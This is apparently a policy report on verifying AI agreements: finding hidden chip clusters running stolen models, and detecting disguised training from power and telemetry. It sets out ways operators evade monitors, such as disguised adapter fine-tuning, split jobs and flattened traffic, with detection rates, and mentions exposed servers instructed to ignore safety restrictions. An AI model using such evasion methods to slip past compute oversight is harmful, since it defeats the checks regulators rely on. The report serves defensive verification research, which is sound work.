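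Periodic visits have one advantage, which is that they work in data centers with no internet connection, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in *The Chip Security Act*, its campaign supporting the bill. The campaign also quotes a clause that rules out requiring a "kill switch", so even a chip that reported being in the wrong country would keep working.

The act is meant to stop chips from reaching countries such as China, which limits its use against covert clusters. Its central requirement applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would not cover chips bought and installed in Ohio, even if someone used them to run a stolen model.

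### Chips that tracking would miss

The largest gap is the millions of chips sold before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart say verifiers would have to find these by older methods, such as owners' declarations, inspections and cameras. They estimate that adding a secure processor to existing machines would take one to three years to prepare, and that chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years to design, make and distribute widely. Neither measure helps with chips that owners don't declare.

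Gaming chips are another gap in chip tracking. A regulator has to decide which products count as AI chips, and US export rules do this mainly by speed, speed relative to chip size, and whether the maker markets the product for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so 24 cards could hold the 626 GB version of Ergo in their combined 768 GB, with some room for conversations. The connections between cards would be slow and making them work together would take skill, but a patient operator with few users could probably tolerate that.

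Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting consumer chips on a large scale, but 24 cards would not count as large-scale. Registering every gaming computer would close this gap but seriously reduce privacy.

Owners could also report working chips as broken. If 5% of 20 million registered chips broke each year, a million would leave the register. If one in a hundred of those reports were false, 10,000 working chips would go untracked each year, enough for 625 clusters of 16 chips. One remedy is to make owners hand over each broken chip so that an inspector can check its identity and destroy it. This would be tedious but not very difficult.

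### Would the hidden stock wear out?

Supporters of tracking can reply that these gaps will close with time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored building, verifiers only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. That stock can't grow, and its chips will eventually fail.

The chips' failure rate is uncertain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. The share that fails permanently is probably lower, because technicians can return some faulty chips to service. The table shows how many of a million hidden chips would remain at three rates of permanent failure.

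| Chips that fail each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Clusters of 16 after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 774,000 | 599,000 | 37,000 |
| 10% | 590,000 | 349,000 | 22,000 |
| 20% | 328,000 | 107,000 | 6,700 |

Even if 20% of the hidden chips failed each year, the rest could supply thousands of small clusters a decade later. Wear would do more to stop an individual operator. At a 10% annual failure rate, an operator with 16 chips would lose one or two in a year and could no longer buy replacements legally. But that operator could start with a spare server, or buy parts from someone else with undeclared chips.

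Old chips might also become obsolete before they break. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, partly because newer machines do the same work with less electricity. That efficiency matters much less to someone who can't buy new chips than to a company competing on price. Lui's alleged customers were still paying for A100s, a chip from 2020.

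Better training algorithms make the verifier's job harder. Scher and his MIRI colleagues estimate a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a hidden stock of chips that shrinks by 10% a year can still train 2.7 times as many models of a given ability each year as it could the year before. Old hardware would become less able to build the most advanced models, because those keep growing. But an operator who only wants to run a model that is already stolen doesn't need to keep up. Sixteen H100s that can run Mistral Large 4 today will be able to run it for as long as the chips last.

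## What can informants, intercepted communications and financial records reveal?

A hidden cluster needs people to buy its chips, install them and keep them running. These people can talk, and they leave messages and payments that others can find. A good tip includes an address, so the verifier doesn't have to search millions of buildings. This makes such sources attractive for finding small clusters, whose heat and electricity use look ordinary.

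*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement. Three depend mainly on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. All three have a long history and need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be ready in less than a year.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is about projects that use thousands of chips for months. Wasil and colleagues, who also recommend whistleblowers and financial monitoring, leave unauthorized inference to future work. We therefore have to work out separately how well these methods would detect 16 chips running a stolen model.

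### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower program gives employees a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a design in which employers regularly send staff to an office that the verifier controls. Ordinary secure messaging isn't enough, because an employer may be filming its staff or tampering with their computers. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so the employer can't tell who reported a violation.

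During the visit, employees check the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work. A technician who looks after 1,200 servers would notice that the declaration lists only 1,000, even if nobody had told her about a violation. The verifier can also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the proposal doesn't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

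The employer needs protection too. Both sides agree on the questions beforehand, and staff may describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code. The verifier pays rewards only after confirming a claim independently, to discourage false accusations.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. In 2023 the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and rewarded 68 people. A verifier should expect to sort through many tips for each useful one, though these figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because cases take years and only large penalties qualify for rewards.

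Office visits only work if the employer discloses its employees, and a criminal group with two servers in a rented shop won't send anyone. To find hidden clusters, the verifier would have to reach the people around them, such as electricians, chip resellers and cloud company staff. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign a strict agreement only if many people were worried about AI. That is plausible for a large company, but a criminal group can recruit people who don't share that worry, and a state can deter whistleblowing by choosing staff it can punish.

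### How many people have to know?

The more people know about a cluster, the more likely one of them is to talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 credited contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. Someone who steals a model needs almost none of these people, because the software for running large models is free and the stolen model can help with the engineering.

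There don't seem to be any published staffing figures for covert clusters, so the numbers here are rough estimates. An insider is anyone who knows enough to give a useful tip, including a contractor who has seen racks of AI servers in a supposed furniture warehouse.

A hidden site with 16 chips might need four insiders: an organizer, a buyer and two engineers. A site with 1,000 chips also needs electricians, cooling contractors, network technicians and people to replace broken parts, perhaps 30 people in all. At 10,000 chips, the operator has to build or convert a 10 MW facility and staff it around the clock, which might take 200 people.

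Suppose each insider independently has the same chance, *p*, of disclosing the cluster to the verifier in a given year. The chance that all *n* insiders stay silent that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The three values of *p* in the table are assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Insiders (estimate) | Disclosure within a year if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 5% |
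|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.4% | 4% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

At *p* = 1%, a 10,000-chip cluster would probably be exposed within a year, while a 16-chip cluster would have only an 18% chance of exposure over five years. Sixteen chips need six months for a training run of 10²³ FLOP, and the chance of a disclosure in that time is only 2%.

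Nobody knows the true value of *p*. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) uses past cases of people who spoke up to design a reporting program, but those cases can't show how many others kept quiet.

Insiders also don't decide independently whether to talk, because the same person usually hires and watches them all. Suppose half of all operators choose staff so loyal that nobody ever talks, while each insider at the other half has a 2% chance of talking per year. The average chance per insider is still 1%, but the chance that someone in a 200-person cluster talks within a year falls from 87% to 49%. Adding more insiders barely raises that chance, because staff at half of the operators never talk.

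Hiding a cluster from other detection methods can increase the number of insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an operator who puts a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have built one. An ordinary industrial building avoids this problem. Teague notes that its equipment can arrive in normal shipments and that nobody would find it unusual for staff to come and go.

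### Recruited agents and missing specialists

An intelligence agency can recruit someone inside the operation instead of waiting for a volunteer, but it first has to know whom to approach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests starting with people and organizations likely to do forbidden work, much as agencies have searched for secret weapons programs. According to the paper, AI projects will probably be harder to find than weapons programs, because only the chips and data centers are physically conspicuous and research needs relatively few chips.

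The catalog also proposes sting operations. An undercover officer could pretend to recruit for a covert project, or offer to buy chips from owners who might sell them illegally. An officer posing as a black-market chip dealer could even catch a buyer who works alone and so has no colleagues to report them. Courts would need to check that the officer hadn't talked an innocent person into a crime.

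The activities of specialists can also provide a lead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and suspected that they were working on a bomb. A verifier could look for AI researchers who leave their jobs without explanation or suddenly stop publishing. This might reveal an attempt to build a new frontier model, but it is less likely to reveal a cluster that runs an existing one, because many thousands of ordinary engineers know how to do that.

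Few people have the skills a thief would need to extract a chip's private key and fake its location. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. A verifier could give most of them a safe way to report a suspicious job offer.

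We can't tell from public information how well agencies would do at this, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay published by the CIA, argues that AI will make recruited sources more valuable by filling other channels with disinformation and noise. But it warns that a state could also use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make recruiting harder.

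### Lessons from secret weapons programs

Past weapons programs are the best available evidence on whether secrets on this scale leak. The table covers three nuclear cases and the Soviet biological weapons program. The durations are approximate because the starting dates are disputed.

| Program | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it | Stage at exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2 years, to 2002 | Intelligence agencies and an Iranian dissident group | Under construction |
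| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2 to 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Under construction |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons program | 10 years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, followed by inspections | Close to a weapon |
| Soviet biological weapons program | 15 years, to 1989 | A senior scientist who defected | In production |

Other governments knew about Iran's Natanz and Fordow plants before either could enrich uranium, so both count as intelligence successes. A dissident group usually gets the credit for exposing Natanz, but Baker finds it more convincing that US intelligence had already tipped off the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran reported Fordow itself, apparently after learning that Western agencies had found it.

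But the agencies had missed a lot. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been working on centrifuges, which enrich uranium, for 18 years. The small workshops and purchases that came first were harder to expose than a big building, and a 16-chip cluster is more like a workshop.

The failure in Iraq was much clearer. Its secret nuclear program used buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting. When the United States began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

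The Soviet Union hid an even larger program. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but then employed around 30,000 people in a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists believed this explanation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, gave the first detailed account from inside the network.

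The Soviet case suggests that *p* can be extremely low in a police state. Many of the 30,000 workers believed they were making medicines. If only 1,000 understood the real purpose, *p* would have to be about 0.005% a year to give an even chance that none of them revealed it in 15 years. That is 20 times lower than the lowest value in the staffing table. At that rate, even a 10,000-chip cluster with 200 insiders would have only a 1% chance of exposure each year.

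These programs may not be typical, because we only know about the ones that came out. Baker thinks few successful nuclear programs remain unknown, since states gain prestige and deterrence by announcing their weapons, and new governments sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid. Neither reason applies to a criminal group, or to a state that uses a stolen model for spying.

Someone also has to be able to follow up on tips. Baker looked at four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear sites. Intelligence tips were the main trigger for the investigation in three of them, and the agency's routine inspections were the main trigger in none. But governments often won't reveal how they know something, and other countries may suspect a political motive. An inspection gives those countries evidence they can judge for themselves.

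Inspectors looking for a small AI cluster would have a harder task than nuclear inspectors. In June 1991, nuclear inspectors photographed Iraqis trying to truck enormous magnets away from a uranium enrichment project, whereas two AI servers fit in one van. Uranium work also leaves distinctive particles, which the IAEA found at three undeclared sites in Iran, but an empty room that once held servers might contain no stronger evidence than a large power socket. A thief with 16 chips can fine-tune a stolen model in less than a day, while even the quickest exposure in the table took about two years.

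The comparison with nuclear programs is better for a large cluster built by a state. Such a cluster requires many people and extensive construction, and its operator depends on far fewer suppliers than a nuclear program does.

### Purchases and payments

Banks already look for suspicious payments, and in the United States they send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Wasil and colleagues describe one report that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. They suggest that banks could also flag large purchases of AI hardware, which investigators would compare with customs records.

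A large cluster would be hard to pay for secretly. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million and 10,000 cost more than $300 million. If a company with no known AI business spent $31 million on servers, that would warrant an inspection. The buyer could split the purchase among shell companies, but each would need a bank account and someone to sign for it, so more insiders would be involved.

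Half a million dollars for two servers is an ordinary business expense, and renting 16 chips would look like a small software company's cloud bill. A bank sees the payment to a computer dealer, but usually not what the dealer delivered. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, so a report about a computer purchase could easily go unread.

Customs records have similar limits. An unexplained surge in a country's chip imports might reveal a large project, but not two servers among thousands. Smugglers also falsify customs paperwork, and Wasil and colleagues add that operators can use older chips or ones made in their own country.

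Financial records are probably more useful once the verifier has a suspect. Payments to an electrician, a landlord and a chip dealer might each be unremarkable, but together they could reveal the cluster's location. The search would also reveal a great deal about innocent customers, so investigators should have to get a warrant or pass a similar independent check before opening someone's accounts.

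### Intercepted messages and network traffic

People who run a hidden cluster have to coordinate, and their messages can contain information they left out of their paperwork, as the email in the Lui smuggling case did. An agency that intercepted such a message in time could follow the chips to their destination.

An agency could also break into the operator's network. From an administrator's computer, it might see the chips' serial numbers, the size of the weights file and the jobs that were running. This would be some of the strongest evidence available. But the agency has to know whose network to enter, and the operator can keep the cluster off the internet if its users are in the same building.

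In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without its cooperation. They think intelligence and satellites are better at revealing broad patterns, such as investment in chips and power.

Watching internet traffic from outside is unlikely to reveal a small cluster, because inference produces so little of it. A token takes up about four bytes, so the 8,600 tokens a second estimated earlier for 16 H100s come to about 0.3 megabits per second. Chat software often adds a few hundred bytes of formatting to each token. With 200 extra bytes per token, the total would be about 14 megabits per second, roughly the same as three high-definition video streams.

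1,000 chips generating text at the same rate would need only 17 megabits per second to send it without the formatting. Prompts would add a few times that amount. An agent that downloads many web pages could use far more, but that traffic would look like ordinary browsing.

Traffic to and from a covert cluster would normally be encrypted, like most internet traffic. Someone tapping the line could see which computers were communicating, when, and how much data they sent, but couldn't read the data. Software that sends each token as soon as the model generates it produces a stream of small packets, which an analyst might recognize. The operator can remove this pattern by sending the whole answer at once.

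The largest transfer might be the theft of the model's weights. Copying 1.1 TB of weights takes about two and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A victim that monitors its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing. The transfer would look like a company backup to the thief's internet provider, and the thief could then carry the weights to the cluster on a portable drive.

### Model servers left open to the internet

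Some operators make their servers easy to find. Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts connections only from that computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to look for Ollama servers that anyone could reach.

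Over 293 days, SentinelLABS found 175,108 servers running AI models in 130 countries, The Hacker News (2026) reported. A little over 30% were in China. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety restrictions. There may be more, because the researchers could only count instructions that the servers revealed.

Most of these servers were far less capable than a cluster running a stolen frontier model. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, about 1% as many as Mistral Large 4, and the leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. All three are open-weight, so running them is not suspicious.

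The scan could find only servers that their operators had left open, by mistake or on purpose. It missed servers that used Ollama's default setting or were behind a private network. We therefore can't use the count of 175,108 to estimate how many model servers exist or what share a verifier could find. The scan also didn't cover other programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, which large clusters tend to use.

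SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers and describes nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The word "anonymous" probably overstates the problem, since an internet provider can often identify a customer from an internet address if a court orders it to. Investigators might find it harder to act quickly, because more than a third of the servers appeared only once in the 293 days, although some may be home computers whose addresses had changed.

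## Can a monitor tell training from inference in a declared data center?

An operator could try to avoid suspicion by using a declared data center, where inspectors expect heavy electricity use and network traffic. For example, a company licensed only to serve existing models to customers could load a stolen model onto a few of its servers at night and fine-tune it.

The MIRI draft would let this company keep running existing models but would limit how much it could train them, so whoever enforces the agreement has to tell the two apart. A dishonest operator can falsify its records, so researchers have tried to recognize training from physical measurements, mainly of electric power.

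### The rhythm of a training run

When many chips train a model together, each one processes a different share of the data. Each chip calculates how the weights should change, then the chips exchange results, update the weights and start the next round. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they communicate. A round takes about a second, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second.

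*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each training round and power drops by about 30% for the rest. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on a large cluster, the data center's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts at a time.

Inference has no such shared schedule. Chips that serve different customers don't have to wait for each other, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Processing a prompt also takes more power than generating the answer. Total power draw may fluctuate a lot, but it shouldn't have a steady rhythm.

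### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

A verifier could clamp a meter onto a data center's main supply cable and look for this rhythm without relying on the operator's software. Kimpson and his co-authors tested the idea on simulated data, because companies keep detailed measurements of their data centers' power secret. In each simulation, one large job had 90% of the AI work's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The goal was to tell whether the large job was training or inference.

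The rhythm of real training isn't perfectly steady, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every round for seconds or hours. In the simulations, a simple test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of training with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a rhythm as it drifts. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The strength of each frequency is the natural logarithm of its power divided by the frame's median. The tracker then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

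score = (total strength along the path − number of steps between neighboring frequencies) ÷ 36

For example, a rhythm with 7.4 times the median power has a strength of 2 in each frame, because the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. If the rhythm never moves, the score is 2. If it moves one step from each frame to the next, the 35 steps reduce the score to about 1.03. Both scores are above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. One recording of inference scored 0.73, because the best path only connected random fluctuations.

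With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training at every level of drift in the test. The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaging the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. A utility's smart meter, which records use every 15 to 60 minutes, is at least 1,800 times too slow.

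### Operators who try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of the recordings. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings.

Most large training runs last much longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine many recordings. Reacting to every alarm would be impractical, because a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues used a statistical test that adds up evidence from successive recordings and raises an alarm only when the total is strong. The test raised a false alarm in 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The table shows the share of disguised training runs the test caught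 for each of the two most effective disguises, based on 200 simulated runs per disguise.

| Time watched | Disguise that needs 267% more compute | Disguise that needs 93% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Most of the runs that survived the day would probably have escaped this test however long the verifier watched.

The extra compute is how much more an operator would need to train a disguised model to the same quality as an undisguised one. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with 30 million parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 35,000 times as many, so the extra compute could be quite different for a real project.

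The paper concludes that hiding training is expensive. This is true for a company training a frontier model, where 93% more compute could cost many millions of dollars, but much less true for a thief. Fine-tuning Mistral Large 4 on a billion tokens takes about 14 hours on 16 H100s, and 93% more compute would raise that to about 27 hours.

### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has published a test of this tracker on a real data center. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference part themselves from how serving software schedules its work. They haven't compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

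Some permitted work is probably quite regular. A company that tests a model on a large batch of questions, for example, may repeat the same steps at even intervals. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that had a training-like cycle but didn't train a model, including a non-AI program and a chip's own power controller. Each of the three classification methods they tried labeled at least 97% of the recordings from every load as training. An alarm would therefore justify an inspector's visit but wouldn't prove a violation.

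Operators may also install equipment that smooths a data center's power use, to protect the grid. In the simulations, filtering out half of the rhythm barely affected the tracker, but filtering out at least 90% of it near the middle of the tracker's frequency range cut the detection rate to 45–63%. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate an energy store, such as a large battery, that could flatten the power use completely. At a site with one, the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips or on the battery.

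### Small jobs in a large data center

The tracker is designed to detect a training run that dominates the building's power use, so it is poorly suited to finding a thief's fine-tuning job. The simulations without a large training run included small training jobs, each using about 1.25% of the AI work's peak power, and the alarm threshold allows for them. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, a job on 16 chips would use 0.16% of the power, about one-eighth of a small job's share.

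The tracker caught training runs that used only 20% of the power, but in those simulations other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. Other classifiers caught a run that shared the power equally with unrelated work. Neither result shows whether a verifier could find a job that uses 1% of the power in a data center otherwise running inference.

A verifier could put a meter on every server, so that a small job would account for most of the power measured on its own machines. But that would take 1,250 meters for 10,000 chips, and the rhythm in the power draw might be much weaker. When Kimpson and colleagues measured training on a single A100, the power varied by only a few watts out of about 370, because one chip has no others to communicate with. They have no measurements for a group of 16 chips.

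A monitor could also check total energy, since a data center that uses more electricity than its declared work should need may be doing other work too. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100s to work out how much hidden computing this uncertainty allows.

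In the worst case, the upper bound on hidden work was 116% of the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because it measures capacity in the declared number format, and some other formats are faster. One way of scheduling the work would hide at least 41%. If the same 41% applied to 1,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²³ FLOP in about three days.

The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can rerun the declared work and the operator accepts strict conditions. This would be a big improvement for an agreement about large training runs. But 5.9% of the capacity of 1,000 chips is still equal to the full capacity of 59 chips, and a thief may need only 16.

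### Measurements on individual chips

Three recent studies measured single chips or servers instead of whole buildings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 open-weight AI models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. Training was easiest to recognize by the brief dip in power when the software updated the weights.

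In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these readings once a second on nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing new ways to disguise training and improving the classifier meant to detect it.

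*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that doesn't need examples of training. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 while it was idle or serving a model, and had the monitor flag anything that looked different.

| Study | Test data | Main result | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary recordings and 680 disguised ones | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
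| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2% classified correctly | 43% to 87% caught |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 episodes of hidden training caught | At least 99.9% caught, but without the disguise that was hardest in the other studies |

Gargiulo and Kulp, like Rahman and Tajdari, had the most trouble with disguised adapter fine-tuning, which has the lowest figure in the table, 43%. A thief with few chips would probably use adapters anyway, because they need much less memory than full fine-tuning.

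The low detection rates apply to disguises that weren't in the classifier's training data. After Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise, their classifier detected it every time. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip in power during a weight update. Both improvements are encouraging, but an operator could respond with another disguise, and neither study can show whether monitors or operators would eventually win.

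A large stolen model needs many chips, which may help the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips in one server, even when they disguised it. But their four multi-chip disguises didn't include adapter fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the weakest result would improve with more chips. None of the three studies reports a test of ordinary reinforcement learning, which can spend most of its time generating attempts, and that is inference.

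### False alarms and false readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified 3.06% of other work as training. In a data center with 10,000 chips, 16 of them fine-tuning a stolen model and the rest serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 305 chips at any moment. Even if it also flagged all 16 that were fine-tuning, about 95% of the flagged chips would be false alarms. Watching for longer would remove the false alarms that come and go, but chips running a program that always resembles training would stay flagged.

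Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be higher or lower, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the test. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was serving a model, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour per chip.

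An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip ran non-AI programs. It can also miss hidden training, without any sign of a problem, if its reference recordings contain some training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise those recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with known training.

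These precautions would take a lot of work in a real data center. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters, while a company may serve dozens of models and change them every month. Inspectors would have to record each new kind of workload before the company could run it without setting off alarms.

The choice between a probe and telemetry depends mainly on whom the verifier can trust. Telemetry needs no new equipment, but an operator who controls the software can falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against such an operator, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the necessary protections don't exist yet. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this problem, but someone has to install one for every chip and prevent tampering.

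### Customers who rent their chips

A cloud company can usually trust its chips' telemetry because it controls the machines and the customer controls only the programs running on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud companies already keep business records of which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. It also reports that classifiers using this kind of data have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to hide it.

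A cloud company normally doesn't look at a customer's files. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, describes how the largest companies use encryption and privacy promises to protect customers' data. It warns that governments could force these companies to disclose more than records of computing use, which might infringe on civil liberties. Counting chip-hours avoids most of this problem but reveals much less about the customer's work.

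The cloud company can also check who its customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes rules like those that require banks to identify their customers. As Ansari describes the scheme, a cloud company would verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a reporting threshold.

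Renting out chips also gives the verifier more control than selling them. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a cloud company can restrict access by country, while export controls give a government no direct control over where a physical chip goes after its first destination. A cloud company can also cut off a suspicious customer immediately, which nobody can do to the owner of a smuggled server.

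The United States briefly had rules of this kind. An executive order in October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, and for reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times as many as a thief would need to run Mistral Large 4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

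Even a much lower threshold would miss small jobs. Fine-tuning Mistral Large 4 on a billion tokens takes about 220 chip-hours, while renting 16 chips for a month provides about 11,700. Any threshold low enough to flag the fine-tuning job would also flag a great many ordinary companies. Identity checks could reveal a customer with no plausible reason to rent the chips, but the smuggling cases suggest that a front company with convincing paperwork might pass.

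### Work split between accounts

A customer could split a larger job among several accounts or cloud companies to stay below a threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this "structuring", after the splitting of bank transactions to avoid reports. According to the paper, a single cloud company should be able to find work split among its own data centers fairly easily, because it has all the records. Work split among several companies is much harder to find, since each has only part of the evidence.

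Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (2026). They analyzed a range of possible evaders, using what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud companies' abilities, and concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each company recognizing training on its own machines. If a customer split a disguised job between two companies, and each independently had a 43% chance of recognizing its half, the chance that both would is only 18%.

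Companies would also have to compare their records. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that structuring is hard to detect unless companies share records, and that it has become more practical because newer training methods need much less communication between sites. The developers of INTELLECT-1, an openly documented model, trained it over the internet on computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

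Structuring, which means splitting a job to stay below a threshold, matters most for big post-training projects such as INTELLECT-3, which took up to 740,000 chip-hours. A thief doesn't need to split a small fine-tuning job, because it is already below any threshold that governments are likely to set.

None of these tests can show whose model is running. If a company with a license to serve models ran a stolen one, even a perfect classifier would label the work as inference, which the license allows. To catch the company, the verifier would have to establish which model the company's chips were running.

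## Can a monitor tell which model a declared data center is running?

A model's answer depends on its weights, so a verifier who has the question, the declared model and a record of the settings can rerun the model to find what the answer should have been. If a data center logs an answer as Mistral Large 4's, but rerunning Mistral Large 4 gives different text, then either the log is false or there was a technical fault. Recomputation can identify the model that did the work, which power measurements can't. But it only helps if the operator can't change the records before the check.

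### How the check would work

The fullest plan is a working draft by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written at MIRI. It relies on network taps like those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design that Cankaya and four co-authors published at Oxford in April 2026. The check would have five steps:

1. The operator registers each model it is allowed to run by giving the authority a hash of the weights. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file.
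2. Taps on every cable in or out calculate hashes of the passing data and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the data itself, along with a log of the models and settings it used.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to put the matching data into a sealed room of trusted computers.
4. Those computers recalculate the hashes to confirm that the data is genuine, then rerun the work on the declared model.
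5. They compare the results and release a short verdict.

Suppose a company licensed to run Mistral Large 4 secretly answers a customer with a stolen model. The taps hash the answer as it leaves. If the verifier picks that hash to check months later, the company can hand over the real answer, which Mistral Large 4 won't reproduce, or invent an answer that Mistral Large 4 would have given, which won't match the hash. If it hands over nothing, it fails the check.

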